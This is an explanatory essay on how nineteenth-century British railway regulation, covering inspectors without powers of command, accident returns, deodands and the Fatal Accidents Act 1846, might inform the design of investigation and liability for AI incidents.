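# What early railway regulation offers the design of AI incident investigation and liability

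## Two questions after an accident: why it happened and who pays

When a private company's machine kills or injures people, a state can respond with accident investigation and civil liability. Investigators look for causes and publish findings that might prevent another accident, while courts decide whether the company must pay the victims. Britain set up both for its railways in the 1840s. From 1840, government inspectors could examine a line and report on it but could not give the company orders, and in 1846 Parliament gave the families of people killed in accidents a right to sue. Lawmakers and technology companies now face similar choices about artificial intelligence (AI), and they can study about sixty years of results from the nineteenth-century railways.

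### Railways without a public investigator

William Huskisson, a member of Parliament and former minister, died on the opening day of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, 15 September 1830. During a stop for water, he had walked along the track to greet the prime minister, the Duke of Wellington, when the locomotive Rocket approached on the neighbouring line. Rocket had no brakes. The driver threw it into reverse, which took ten seconds to engage, and the engine ran over Huskisson's leg. A coroner's jury met in Eccles the next morning, and the coroner was in a hurry because another inquest was due that afternoon. No witness could recall a signal flag on any of the engines, although the railway should have had a system of warning flags. After the inquest, no public body had a duty to find out what had happened to the flags, or whether an engine without brakes should have been running past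 a stationary train.

Private companies built and ran the railways, each under its own Act of Parliament. These Acts authorised construction and normally capped charges, but The Peel Web's *Railway accidents* explains that Britain had virtually no general railway law before 1840. Rules varied from line to line. In April 1839, Poulett Thomson, president of the Board of Trade (the department that would later supervise the companies), gave this variation as one reason for an inquiry, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Parliament could have attached safety terms to each company's Act but had mostly failed to do so. Hansard also records that Thomson had conceded in February that the committees on railway bills attended to private interests and neglected the public's, and that public feeling had earlier been against regulation.

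Some witnesses told the subsequent select committee that the interests of the companies and the public could never conflict. The committee disagreed. The Spectator's *Regulation of Railways*, an October 1839 article on the committee's report, gives the example of the Leeds and Selby company, which raised its fares, lost 12,000 passengers over a certain period and made £1,300 more profit. The example concerns prices, not safety, but it weakens the witnesses' general argument because it shows that a company with a practical monopoly could serve the public worse and earn more. The committee was timid about collisions. It mentioned schemes for preventing them but declined to judge the schemes, which it considered outside its remit.

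Opponents of government supervision made a better argument when the Commons debated a railways bill on 23 July 1840. In Hansard's *House Of Commons* report for that day, one member argued that the directors, guided by their engineers, were already responsible for opening a safe line. If they opened it too early and the public suffered, he said, a court would make them pay damages in proportion to the offence. Another member wanted to leave "the undivided responsibility" with the companies because he feared a government engineer would dilute it. This reasoning had some force for passengers who survived a crash, but it was wrong in law for those who died.

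### What the civil courts would pay for

In *Baker v Bolton and others*, decided on 8 December 1808, a man sued after an accident threw him and his wife from the roof of a coach and she died. He claimed for the loss of her "comfort, fellowship, and assistance". Lord Ellenborough allowed the jury to compensate him for his own bruises, and for his distress and the loss of his wife's company up to the moment of her death, but not after it. Ellenborough ruled that a person's death was not in itself a wrong for which anyone else could sue.

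The legal scholar Gray notes that the rule covered claims for negligence as well as claims for lost services, so a widow could not avoid it by proving that a railway had been careless. The victim's own claim for negligence also ended with his death, according to *Searching for pigeons in the belfry*, Kirton-Darling's study of the inquest and the family. The preamble to the UK Parliament's *Fatal Accidents Act 1846* confirms that "no Action at Law is now maintainable" against a person who wrongfully caused a death. A company might therefore owe damages to a clerk it crippled, but it owed nothing in the civil courts to the family of a clerk it killed. Only the deodand, a forfeit that a coroner's jury could impose on the object that caused a death, made companies pay for fatal accidents, and Parliament abolished it in 1846.

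Survivors' claims depended heavily on what they had to prove. Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care, and a claimant must normally prove it. In *Readhead v Midland Railway*, a passenger's case of 1869, the court held that a railway owed its passengers reasonable care, not a guarantee of safety, because no company could rule out every danger. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm whether or not anyone took care. When a locomotive set fire to a haystack, Justice Blackburn held the railway liable on the principle that people who keep something dangerous must pay for the damage if it escapes. Unusually, that railway ran its engines without authority from Parliament. Most companies had such authority, and the courts required proof of negligence in claims against them. Parliament eventually made railways pay for crops burned by their sparks, at first up to a limit of £100.

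The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how much anyone learns about why an accident happened. A claimant who must prove negligence has to find out what the company knew and did, and the company holds most of the evidence. Under strict liability, the claimant needs to show only that the machine caused the harm. This is cheaper and fairer to victims who cannot see the company's records, but the court may never ask why the engine threw sparks.

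### The coroner's inquest

The coroner's inquest, a public hearing into a death, investigated why the accident happened. Kirton-Darling describes it as a local and popular court, where neighbours served as the jury and the hearing often took place in a public house. According to one historian, no other court admitted working-class jurors. The railway companies took inquests seriously and almost always sent a lawyer and at least one director. An inquest could open the day after the accident, close to the scene, while witnesses still remembered what they had seen.

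The inquest had large gaps as a means of learning from accidents. It required a death, so there was no inquest after a collision that everyone survived. Each jury considered a single case and then dispersed, so if the same fault caused crashes on two distant lines, the two juries might never hear of each other. The coroner also controlled the evidence. Dickens Journals Online, an archive of the magazines that Charles Dickens edited, carries a report of a railway inquiry in which the coroner refused to call Captain Laffan, a government inspector, although relatives of the dead had asked for him. The writer thought the first inquest's verdict decisive and the second's "unmeaning".

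Government inspectors did not immediately replace the inquest. According to Hansard, a speaker in the House of Lords said in June 1845 that the railway department still usually waited for the inquest's report unless the case was very serious.

### Four jobs

After a serious accident a state has four jobs to do, and in the 1830s it did each of them only in part.

| Job | Question to answer | Who did it in the 1830s |
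|---|---|---|
| Investigating | Why did it happen, and what would prevent a repetition? | Coroners' juries, for deaths only |
| Setting rules | What must every company do from now on? | Parliament, one company at a time; directors, through by-laws |
| Punishing | Who committed an offence? | The criminal courts, sometimes after a coroner's jury had named a culprit |
| Compensating | Who pays the victim, and how much? | The civil courts, for survivors only |

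A single body may do some of these jobs badly if it does them together. Investigation and punishment are the hardest to combine, because both depend on the same witnesses. A signalman who expects to be prosecuted has good reason to say little, and he may be the only person who knows what happened. In a Commons debate in July 1840, recorded in Hansard, a member observed that the men involved in an accident were naturally anxious to hide it from their employers, and that the directors of a long line might know nothing about it. Since these men already hid accidents from directors who could dismiss them, they were unlikely to confide in an official with the power to prosecute.

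Punishment also narrows the inquiry. A criminal court has to decide whether a particular person is guilty, whereas the useful finding may concern a timetable, a badly placed signal or a shortage of staff. Coroners' juries worked under both pressures. In June 1851, after Captain Laffan's report on an accident on the Cheshire Junction line, Sir Denham Norreys asked in the Commons whether the government would prosecute the line's directors. According to Hansard, Henry Labouchere replied that a coroner's jury had already returned a verdict of manslaughter against them, so nobody could expect the government to start its own prosecution. Witnesses at that inquest had therefore given evidence at a hearing that could end in an accusation of manslaughter, though the exchange does not prove that any of them held back.

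A body that both sets rules and investigates accidents has a different difficulty, because one of its own rules may have caused the accident. In the 1840 debate one member admitted that the junction of the Greenwich and Croydon railways was badly made and blamed the Act of Parliament that governed it. Legislators could say this about an old Act without much embarrassment, but a permanent regulator that had approved the junction the year before would have found it harder. Compensation also fits poorly with investigation, because a civil claim ends when the two sides agree on a sum, even if neither has found the cause.

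Separation has its own drawbacks. Several bodies may question the same witnesses and compete for the same wreckage, and a rule-maker that never visits accident sites loses one of its best sources of knowledge. Separation also leaves unclear who should act when an investigator finds a danger but has no power to remove it.

### AI incidents and the comparison with railways

An AI agent uses computer tools to take a series of actions, such as running programs, sending messages or changing files, with little human direction. Many other AI systems answer questions and leave the user to act on the answer. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

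An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks the limits set for it, such as when an agent that handles a firm's invoices pays a large sum to the wrong account. If an employee spots the mistake before the money leaves, it is a near miss, an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. The railway equivalent is a signalman who sees two trains on the same line and stops one of them in time. Near misses are useful because they reveal the same faults as accidents with much less harm. But they leave no victim to complain and no death for a coroner to examine, so outsiders usually hear of them only if the operator chooses to disclose them.

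People compare the railway and AI industries mainly because, in both, private companies introduced a powerful new technology before legislators understood it well, and the evidence of what went wrong stayed largely inside the firm. Railway accidents were easier to investigate in one respect, because a juror or a journalist could look at the wrecked train. An AI agent leaves records on computers that the developer or its customer controls, so outsiders need their cooperation to explain a failure. For example, the investigation of the 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, went ahead by invitation.

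Historical analogies are contested, and either side can easily find one. The history of American steamboats seems to favour detailed law and strong central enforcement. In 1838 Congress passed a loosely worded Act that required "suitable" lifeboats and let inspectors appointed by local judges decide what that meant. When the *Henry Clay* was lost on the Hudson in 1852, it had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers, and at least seventy people died. Congress wrote stricter standards within weeks but kept enforcement local. An explosion aboard the overloaded *Sultana* killed more than 1,700 people in 1865, and a central inspection service followed in 1871.

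The history of British road vehicles seems to support restraint in regulation. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Its drafters had steam engines of twelve to fourteen tons in mind, but it applied equally to the light motor cars of the 1890s until Parliament relaxed it in 1896. Some commentators blame the Act for Britain's late start in car manufacturing, which is plausible but hard to prove.

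Both stories can be applied to California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the largest AI models assess the models' risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Some critics called its standards too vague, as the steamboat Act's were. Others feared that fixed thresholds and heavy duties would hold back a technology that was still changing, as the red flag rule did. An analogy with a whole industry settles very little, because the person who draws it can choose which feature to emphasise.

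A more reliable test for transfer is to take one feature at a time, identify what made it work on the railways, and check whether that condition holds for AI. The first step requires evidence that the feature itself produced the result, rather than something else that changed in the same years, such as better brakes or more experienced drivers. If the condition also holds for AI, the feature carries over. If the condition is missing but law or engineering could supply it, the feature carries over with changes. If neither could, the feature does not carry over, however close the resemblance looks.

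The coroner's inquest can be used to test the method. Its local jury worked, so far as it did, because a fatal crash happened in one place, in front of witnesses who lived or worked nearby, and left physical remains that a layman could inspect. A faulty AI agent may act for customers in many countries within the same hour and leave only technical logs, so a jury of neighbours has no equivalent. The inquest's public hearing of evidence depends on a different condition, that someone outside the company can decide which witnesses to call. AI developers do not give outsiders that power on their own, but a legislature could.

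## 1840 to 1845: inspectors who could look but not command

The railways bill that the Commons had debated in July 1840 became law on 10 August. Lord Clarendon, who took it through the Lords, called it a compromise and an experiment. According to Hansard, he said there was a clear understanding that the Board of Trade would ask for more power if the bill gave it too little. The Board asked for more within a year and got some of it in 1842, but by 1845 it still could not order a company to change a working railway.

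### The Railway Regulation Act 1840

UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1840* begins by requiring a company to give the Board one calendar month's written notice before opening a line to passengers or goods. A company forfeited £20 for each day it ran a line without proper notice. The Board would therefore know about a new line in advance, but it could not refuse to let the line open.

The Board could also order companies to submit returns of their traffic, their charges and all accidents "attended with personal Injury". A company that wilfully failed to reply within thirty days faced a penalty of £20 for each further day, and an officer who wilfully made a false return committed a misdemeanour. The Board had to demand the same returns from every company at the same time, unless it recorded its grounds for exempting one. It therefore could not easily use this power to question a single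 company it distrusted.

The fifth section created the inspectors by letting the Board authorise "any proper Person" to inspect a railway. Inspectors could enter at all reasonable times and examine the line, stations, works, buildings, engines and carriages. Anyone who wilfully obstructed them faced a fine of up to £10, and up to three months in prison if they did not pay it.

Finally, the Board could disallow the by-laws that companies enforced against the public, but not the rules they made for their own staff. The staff rules mattered more for safety because they governed how trains ran. The Duke of Wellington complained in the Lords that the government could look at the companies' regulations but could not order new ones.

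The Act did not require companies to report accidents promptly, and the returns left out collisions that hurt nobody. Inspectors had a right to examine the railway but not to question the people who worked on it, so in the 1840s they could question a signalman only if the company allowed it. In 1861, according to Hansard, a minister told the Commons that accident inquiries still took place "without the authority of law" and "on sufferance", though he also said that the companies gave all the information they could. The Office of Rail and Road's *175 years making Britain's railways safer* (2015) likewise dates the power to investigate train accidents to 1871.

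### Who the inspectors were

Members of Parliament worried that the inspectors would come from the railway companies themselves. On 30 July 1840 one of them told the Commons he had heard that a gentleman with close railway connections was very anxious to become an inspector. Henry Labouchere, president of the Board of Trade, replied that a great many gentlemen were. According to Hansard, he promised only to exclude people with a current railway connection, and would not say whether a past one should count for or against a candidate. Five days later Lord Wharncliffe asked the Lords to exclude anyone who had held a paid railway office in the previous year. Clarendon preferred to leave the choice to the Board, but the 1840 Act included the restriction, barring anyone who "within One Year of his Appointment" had been a director or had held "any Office of Trust or Profit under any Railway Company".

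The restriction covered only the year before an appointment, so an inspector could still leave for a railway company. According to Steamindex's *Inspecting Officers (Railways)*, Captain Joshua Coddington became an inspector in 1844. While he held the post, companies repeatedly asked him to manage their lines. In 1847 he resigned to become general manager of the Caledonian Railway, on very advantageous terms and with ten years' tenure guaranteed. The law did nothing to remove the temptation to favour a company that wanted to hire him, though Coddington may never have done so.

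The Board recruited its inspectors from the Royal Engineers, the army's engineering corps. Sir Frederic Smith was the first inspector-general, and General Charles Pasley succeeded him in 1841. Smith's early colleagues were Lieutenant-Colonel Thomson and Captain Melhuish. An essay on signalling and law, *Is Lawrence Lessig's concept of "code v law" anticipated by the development...*, puts the usual number of inspectors at only three or four.

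Army officers owed neither their rank nor their past income to a railway, but they had to learn much of the work as they went along. Melhuish inspected the first new line on 28 October 1840. According to Warburton's *The Railway Inspectorate*, the inspectors had no set procedure and studied the practices of the companies they visited. Critics doubted whether soldiers could judge large civil engineering works, sometimes with good reason. Pasley approved the North British Railway's line from Edinburgh to Berwick in June 1846, but heavy rain that September made nineteen miles of it unusable. He left in November, when a reorganisation abolished his post.

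The inspectors also depended on the companies for information. In September 1840 Thomson examined the Eastern Counties Railway after several accidents, accompanied by its engineer and some of its directors. The Spectator carried a report praising the directors for their wish to help with "a thorough and searching investigation". Their help no doubt made the visit easier, but it also meant that the people with most to lose from Thomson's findings were showing him round.

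### Howden, August 1840

Smith's first report concerned an accident that happened three days before the Act became law. On 7 August 1840 a train on the Hull and Selby Railway was carrying both passengers and freight. One wagon held an iron casting, part of a weighing machine for Hull station, which was too big for the wagon and stuck out. Transport Policing History's *An Early Railway Accident and An Early Railway Policeman* reprints the evidence of Jonathan Dunn, a railway constable on duty near Howden. Dunn saw something hanging over the side of a truck as the train passed and mentioned it to a man repairing the line. Almost at once he heard a great crash. The casting had fallen, and the carriages behind had run into it and left the rails. Five people died, three of them instantly. Dunn found no chain on the casting, only a rope half an inch thick, which the friction of the metal had cut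 to pieces.

The coroner's jury acted first, returning a verdict of accidental death. It condemned the "great and inexcusable negligence" of the packing and imposed a deodand of 50 guineas, which it called far too little to express its indignation. It also rebuked the directors for running trains on Sundays, although the accident happened on a Friday. A Leeds newspaper printed the verdict on 15 August.

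Smith had not set out by 19 September, six weeks after the crash, when The Spectator reported that he was "about to proceed shortly" to the line. He must have seen little of the wreck, and he heard mostly the same witnesses as the coroner. But he also had instructions to look into later accidents on the railway, which were outside the scope of a jury dealing with one set of deaths.

The physical cause was clearly an oversized load that ropes alone could not hold. To keep such loads from leaving the goods yard, Smith recommended, among other things, that the foreman of the goods department personally inspect the wagons and confirm in writing that they were secure. The jury had told the company that its packing was disgraceful, whereas Smith proposed making a particular employee responsible for checking it. This was a recommendation in the strict sense, meaning that an investigator's advice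 does not by itself create a legal duty to follow it. The Hull and Selby could adopt, alter or ignore it without penalty under the Act.

### The power to postpone an opening

Many accidents in the autumn of 1840 led Labouchere to propose much wider powers for the Board in 1841. His bill would have let the Board direct how companies ran parts of their business. A select committee advised against this, and Labouchere came to agree. Early in 1842 William Gladstone, vice-president of the Board in the next government, introduced a narrower bill.

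The prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, argued in the debate that the Board should suggest and not command. He thought that if a department fixed the interval between the engine and the passenger carriages, the companies would obey, relax their own vigilance and use the government's rule to deflect public anger after a crash. A suggestion would have the opposite effect, because a company that ignored it would bear more of the blame. Thomas Wakley, who had officially investigated several railway deaths, wanted a far more stringent law but thought the railway proprietors had too much influence in the Commons for one to pass. According to Hansard, he predicted that the House would find a remedy when "three or four lords had lost their lives".

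Companies were opening lines before the soil of new cuttings and embankments had settled, so Gladstone asked for one strong power, which would let the Board stop them. Under UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1842*, a company had to give a month's notice before opening a line to passengers and a further ten days' notice that the line was ready for inspection. If the inspector reported in writing that opening would endanger the public, because the works or track were incomplete or because the company had too few staff or facilities to work the line, the Board could postpone the opening for up to a month. It could do so again after each further inspection until the danger was gone. A company that opened a line despite the order forfeited £20 a day.

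The fine came to only about £600 a month, so it cannot explain the whole effect. The order bound the company only if the Board delivered the inspector's report with it, so directors who opened anyway would have been carrying passengers over a line that a government officer had told them in writing was dangerous. Delay was also expensive, because by the time of the inspection a company had spent most of the money needed to build the line and had not yet earned any fares from it. A company in that position was likely to add another signal if the inspector asked for one.

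The power raised standards on new lines because the inspectors saw what each company did well and could expect the next one to match it, long before the Board issued its first written requirements in April 1858. A case from that year shows how the power worked once it was routine. Lieutenant-Colonel William Yolland found that an Irish company had laid out a level crossing where its Act did not allow one. His report, which the Board of Trade published, advised against opening the line between Comber and Ballynahinch "by reason of the incompleteness of the works", almost the exact words of the 1842 Act.

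The power to postpone openings did not apply to lines that were already open, so a company that had built its junctions in 1838 could keep them as they were. The 1842 Act let the Board make a few other binding decisions, such as settling a safety dispute between two companies that shared a station if one of them applied, but none of these powers let an inspector require improvements to a working line. According to the essay on signalling, new railways tended to follow the best practice of their day, but the Board could not force companies to fit the same equipment to old ones.

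Even on a new line, an inspection covered only the line's condition at the time. Pasley approved the Eastern Counties Railway's extension to Cambridge in the summer of 1845. On 4 August, about a week after it opened, a train derailed on it and a stoker died. Speaking for the company in the Commons the next day, Mr Ward attributed the accident to a rail that had risen when its wedge came loose. According to Hansard, he defended the company by saying that Pasley had never seen a line that did its promoters greater credit. Peel had warned that companies would shelter behind government rules, and this company used a government inspection in a similar way.

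### What the Board got to hear about

The 1842 Act also required companies to notify the Board within 48 hours of any accident that caused serious injury to the public using the railway. They faced a penalty of £5 a day if they wilfully failed to do so. The Act let the Board demand returns of serious accidents "whether attended with personal Injury or not". Gladstone's reason was that a company could be very negligent without happening to hurt anyone, which is still the reason for collecting reports of near misses.

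The returns were "privileged Communications" that could "not be Evidence in any Court whatsoever". This was an early form of safe harbour, a legal promise that a prompt, candid report will not be used against the reporter in stated ways. A company could describe a collision to the Board without giving an injured passenger's lawyer a document to use in court. The protection covered only the returns the Board demanded, not the 48-hour notice, and a claimant could still prove the same facts by other means.

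This system largely left out railway workers. The 48-hour rule covered injuries to "the Public", and the Board had not asked companies for full returns of accidents that endangered only their staff. Even the incomplete returns for 1841, which The Peel Web reproduces, list 28 employees killed in such accidents, compared with 24 people killed in accidents that endangered the public through no fault of the passengers.

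On 23 June 1845 Lord Dalhousie, speaking for the Board, described to the Lords how it used this information. He said companies had to report fatal accidents within 48 hours, though the Act covered serious injuries too, and that as far as he knew they always did. Wellington then asked about some luggage trucks that had come off the rails near Bridgewater. Hansard records Dalhousie replying that the Board had received no report and had not known of the accident. The company may not have broken the law, because it did not have to report a derailment that injured no member of the public. The Board had the power to demand returns of such near misses, but often had no way of knowing that one had happened.

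### Whether a letter was enough

Dalhousie explained that the Board usually waited for the inquest before acting. If the circumstances looked unsatisfactory, it sent the inspector-general to view the place and report, then wrote to the company to set out the case and suggest alterations. He regretted that the Board had "no absolute authority to require alterations", but said the responsibility its letter placed on the company was often enough to bring them about.

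The best evidence for that claim is in the Railway Department's report of February 1842. Trains or engines ran into others ahead of them on the same line 17 times in the eight months from August 1840, and five times in the following nine months. The department gave much of the credit to companies that had taken the inspector-general's advice to put up fixed signals at stations, use better tail-lamps and run luggage trains to a timetable. It also credited more experienced drivers and the prosecution of careless ones. The department was judging its own work, and some improvement was likely anyway after the exceptionally bad autumn of 1840. Still, fixed signals and timetables are sensible ways to prevent such collisions, and the companies adopted them without an order. They did so soon after the government had proposed to take much stronger powers, which must have made its advice harder to ignore.

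In one clear case of compliance, the Great Western Railway stopped locking its carriage doors on both sides after the Board asked it to. A disastrous train accident near Paris in May 1842 had made people in Britain afraid of being locked in. Lord Ripon, then president of the Board, made enquiries and told the Lords that only the Great Western locked the doors on both sides. The inspector-general called the practice very dangerous and saw no advantage in it. Ripon wrote to the companies inviting them to stop, and Hansard records him calling this "the utmost extent of interference which the law authorised". On 25 May, according to Hansard, Gladstone said the Great Western was still considering the matter. By 18 June the Commons had heard that it had "instantly complied".

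That day's debate also shows why advice could be better than a rule. A member wanted to make it illegal to lock the door nearest the station. The speaker defending the Board replied that the Greenwich railway locked both doors too, contrary to what Ripon had told the Lords, and that the inspector rather approved. The Greenwich line ran high above the ground between parapets, so passengers who got out in a panic might have had only the other track to stand on. A letter could make an exception for Greenwich, but the proposed law would not have. Hansard records that the clause was defeated by 92 votes to 69.

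The success may not have lasted. In June 1865, after another accident on the Great Western, a member asked the Board to stop companies locking carriage doors for their own convenience. He did not say whether he meant one door or both. The president replied, according to Hansard, that the Board "had no authority on this matter" but would pass on any complaint.

After a fatal accident at Walton Junction in 1862, Captain Henry Tyler, one of the inspectors, urged improvements. The company left the junction unaltered, and in 1867 a second accident there killed eight people. Yolland, who investigated it, wrote that spending a small sum would have prevented the signalman's mistake and saved the company a very large bill for compensation. He questioned whether the Board should keep making inquiries that companies could ignore so completely.

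Unlocking a door cost the Great Western almost nothing, every passenger could see whether the company had done it, and Parliament was considering a railway bill at the time. Improving Walton Junction would have cost money, few passengers would have understood what was wrong with it, and no comparable public alarm kept Tyler's advice in view. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, but they do show a weakness in Peel's assumption that a company would bear more blame for ignoring a suggestion. At Walton, Yolland found that nobody was answerable for the "complete neglect" of Tyler's advice. The only person facing trial was the signalman, who had thirty years' service and was charged with manslaughter.

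## 1846: the deodand ends and families gain the right to sue

In the early 1840s the Board of Trade could do little more than write to a railway company after a fatal accident, but a coroner's jury could try to make the company pay by imposing a deodand, as the Howden jury had done. Parliament abolished deodands on 18 August 1846, and eight days later the Fatal Accidents Act gave the families of the dead a right to damages. The money now went to the widow and children, and the amount depended mainly on what the dead person had earned.

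### How a deodand worked

At the end of an inquest the jury named the movable thing that had caused the death, such as a horse, a cart or a locomotive, and set a value on it. The owner forfeited either the thing itself or that sum to the Crown. In many places the Crown had granted its right to the forfeit to the lord of the manor or a town corporation. The family had no claim to the money, though whoever received it might pass it on to them. Kirton-Darling mentions two London widows who benefited this way in 1825, one from a deodand of £50 on a coach and horses and the other from one of £10 on a cask of ginger.

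Lord Campbell, the lawyer and peer who led the campaign against deodands, explained the rules to the Lords in February 1845. According to Hansard, if a man fell while climbing the wheel of a stationary wagon, the owner forfeited only the wheel. If the wagon was moving, the owner forfeited the wagon, the horses and the load. A moving train could therefore be a very expensive deodand. The owner's fault made no difference in law, but juries let careful owners off and charged careless ones.

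Railway deodands were small at first. In April 1833, after a train of three sand wagons killed a girl called Jane Hazell, a jury levied £2 on one wagon and its sand. A law magazine that Kirton-Darling quotes reported that in 1840 the sums had risen to £500, £800 and finally £2,000.

Companies challenged the large awards in the Court of Queen's Bench, which could quash an inquest's finding, and they usually won. One reason, Campbell explained, was that deodands did not apply to murder or manslaughter. If a jury justified its award by recording gross negligence, the judges could hold that it should have accused somebody of manslaughter instead, and the company would not have to pay.

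Thomas Wakley, the coroner and member of Parliament who had wanted a stricter railway law in 1842, took great care to avoid this result. One of his juries imposed a £2,000 deodand on the London and Birmingham Railway after an accident caused by the carelessness of a man the company had kept on despite very gross offences. Wakley had the written finding checked and approved by the Attorney General and a leading barrister. Hansard records his disappointment when the Queen's Bench declared it worthless.

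### Sonning Cutting, December 1841

On the morning of 24 December 1841 a Great Western goods train ran into fallen earth in Sonning Cutting, between Twyford and Reading. The Spectator reported the next day that the train carried 37 passengers, mostly stonemasons, with their wives. Their carriages were between the engine and a long line of heavily loaded wagons. When the engine ran into the side of the cutting and stopped, the wagons crushed the carriages against the engine, and nine people died.

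An inquest opened near the scene that afternoon and resumed on 28 December. According to Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel testified that the landslip was a new one, close to an earlier slip. The jury attached "great blame" to the company for putting passengers between the engine and the heavy wagons, and set a deodand of £1,000 despite the coroner's reluctance. The finding was useful because the company could not prevent every landslip but could easily have put the carriages elsewhere. Kirton-Darling notes that another historian gives the figure as £1,100. The extra £100 may have come from a separate inquest, since the encyclopedia also mentions a deodand of £100.

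The Times reported that friends of the dead would receive £100 each. Some of them seem to have petitioned Mr Palmer, the local lord of the manor, who replied in the newspaper that he was not sure the deodand belonged to him. The Great Western's accounts show no payment to Palmer, though the company did pay hospital bills for the injured. The families apparently received nothing, even though a jury had found a fault and imposed a deodand for it.

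Two months later William Ewart asked in the Commons whether the government would change the law so that such families could claim. According to Hansard, the Attorney-General answered that he was not aware of any intention to do so.

### Two bills in one session

Campbell introduced a bill in February 1845 to abolish deodands, and Lord Lyttelton introduced one to let families claim damages. Campbell thought the old law absurd, but he admitted that fear of it might make railway directors more careful, and he did not want to abolish it until families could sue. Some people had suggested letting coroners fine whoever was at fault. According to Hansard, Campbell objected that the sight of the body and the details of the death often excited coroners too much for them to judge fairly. Both bills failed that year, and Campbell reintroduced them in 1846.

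His best argument was that a company paid less for killing a passenger than for injuring one. In May 1846 he told the Lord Chancellor that a railway company would be extremely sorry to break one of his limbs but "would not care one farthing" if it killed him. According to Hansard, Lord Denman, the Lord Chief Justice, said in the same debate that deodands were the only security against deaths from reckless conduct, and argued that abolishing them made the compensation bill more necessary. Denman had quashed an £800 deodand in 1842, so he must have known that this security was weak.

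Railway companies stood to gain from the end of deodands and to lose from compensation claims. One historian whom Kirton-Darling quotes credits abolition to private lobbying by lawyers, employers and judges. Campbell expected the companies to resist the compensation bill and, according to Hansard, warned that a single company could muster eighty votes in the Commons. The House nevertheless passed the bill on 11 August, the same day it voted by 51 to 6 to proceed with abolition.

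The arguments against compensation in the Commons were mostly about its cost and unevenness. The Attorney General pointed out that if one railway accident killed an artisan and a man with £10,000 a year, their families would recover different sums for the same act. Sir James Graham was thinking of coal mines, where one badly paid worker's neglect could cause an explosion that killed ninety men. According to Hansard, he feared the owners would then face eighty or ninety lawsuits.

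James Stuart Wortley made the main case for keeping some form of deodand. He said it was the only "cheap and ready compensation" for the poor, and he saw little use in suing a railway servant who could pay nothing. According to Hansard, the Attorney General replied that a deodand reflected the value of the instrument that caused the death, not the extent of the injury. Wortley was right that a lawsuit would be expensive, but he was wrong about whom families could sue, because the final Act made an employer liable wherever the dead person could have sued the employer had they lived.

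Historians disagree about this exchange. Kirton-Darling argues that it took a flexible tool away from local juries and gave families a right that few but the richest could enforce. The legal scholar Donal Nolan considers the criticisms of the Act largely groundless and sees it as a pragmatic, rational response, according to Legal History Blog's summary, *Nolan on the Fatal Accidents Act* (2017). Nolan's view seems fairer for passengers' families, since deodands rarely survived a challenge and the families had no right to the money when they did. Kirton-Darling's is stronger for the poor, who might persuade a jury of neighbours but could seldom afford a barrister.

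### What the Act gave to families

A family could claim only if the dead person could have sued had he lived. The Act, reprinted in Titanic Inquiry Project's *Limitation of Liability Hearings*, required a "wrongful act, neglect, or default" that would have entitled the injured person to damages. The family had to prove the same fault and faced the same defences as he would have, so a passenger's widow had no claim if his own carelessness had contributed to his death. Railway workers' families fared worst, because the rule of common employment barred a worker from suing the company over a fellow worker's mistake.

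The action was for the benefit of the dead person's wife, husband, parents and children. The Act counted grandparents, grandchildren and step-relations among them, but not brothers or sisters. In 1861 a writer in one of Dickens's magazines complained that a niece who depended wholly on her uncle could claim nothing for his death, according to Dickens Journals Online. An earlier draft had named the "next of kin", but Parliament kept the list short because Graham worried that a relative on the other side of the world might collect damages without having lost anything.

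The executor or administrator, who had legal charge of the dead person's estate, brought one action on behalf of all these relatives within twelve months of the death. He had to tell the company whom he was claiming for and what the claim was. The jury set damages in proportion to each relative's loss and decided how to divide the money after any unrecovered legal costs were deducted. The Act gave the damages to the relatives. Sir Frederic Thesiger had proposed paying them into the estate, where creditors would have taken their share first.

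Many poor families had no executor because they could not afford probate, the legal process that confirms one. An amending Act of 1864 let relatives sue in their own names if there was no executor or if the executor had not sued within six months.

### The price of a death

The 1846 Act did not specify whether grief counted as an injury. In *Blake v Midland Railway* (1852), the Court of Queen's Bench decided that it did not and limited damages to the family's financial loss. Campbell, by then Lord Chief Justice, was one of the judges, as the Supreme Court of Canada noted when it followed *Blake* in *Canadian Pacific Railway Company v. Robinson* (1887).

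The Canadian case shows why judges wanted to leave grief out of damages. The trial judge had let the jury consider the anguish of Patrick Flynn's widow and child, and it had awarded the widow $2,000 and the child $1,000. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Its Chief Justice doubted whether anyone could say how much the mother and each child had suffered. Another judge pointed out that a court could never call such an award excessive, because it could not tell how the jury had reached it. These practical difficulties were serious but could be overcome, since Scottish law did compensate families for grief. Parliament eventually added damages for bereavement in England by amending the Fatal Accidents Act 1976, according to Solicitors Journal's *High time for reform of bereavement damages*.

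Under the money-loss rule, a jury had to estimate what the dead person would have provided to the family. In *Taff Vale Railway v Jenkins* (1913), the House of Lords held that the test was the family's reasonable expectation of financial benefit. The table applies this test to three people, using invented figures. It subtracts what the dead person spent on himself from his yearly income and allows the family ten years of the remainder. Ten years is less than a full working life because a man might have died early anyway and the family could invest a lump sum.

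| Person killed | Yearly income | Spent on himself | Family's yearly loss | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional man with a family | £800 | £200 | £600 | £6,000 |
| Labourer with a family | £40 | £15 | £25 | £250 |
| Child of six | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

The child's parents might persuade a jury that he would have supported them in old age, but they would have to subtract the cost of bringing him up. On these figures, the company pays as much for the death of one professional man as for the deaths of 24 labourers. If a safer junction costs £1,000, a company that considers only damages will build it to save one professional man, but not to save three labourers or any number of small children.

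Campbell's complaint about the old law also remained true for many passengers, because the Act made a death expensive for the company only where somebody had lost an income. A child who lost a leg could claim for his injury, but the death of a child, or of a single man whose parents did not depend on him, might cost the company nothing.

Damages did not rise with the company's fault either. Judges warned juries against using them to punish railways, and a labourer's family lost the same £25 a year whether the company had been reckless or only slightly careless. According to Hansard, Campbell had predicted in August 1846 that juries would award enough to "read such companies a proper lesson" if they economised on equipment or employed unskilled people.

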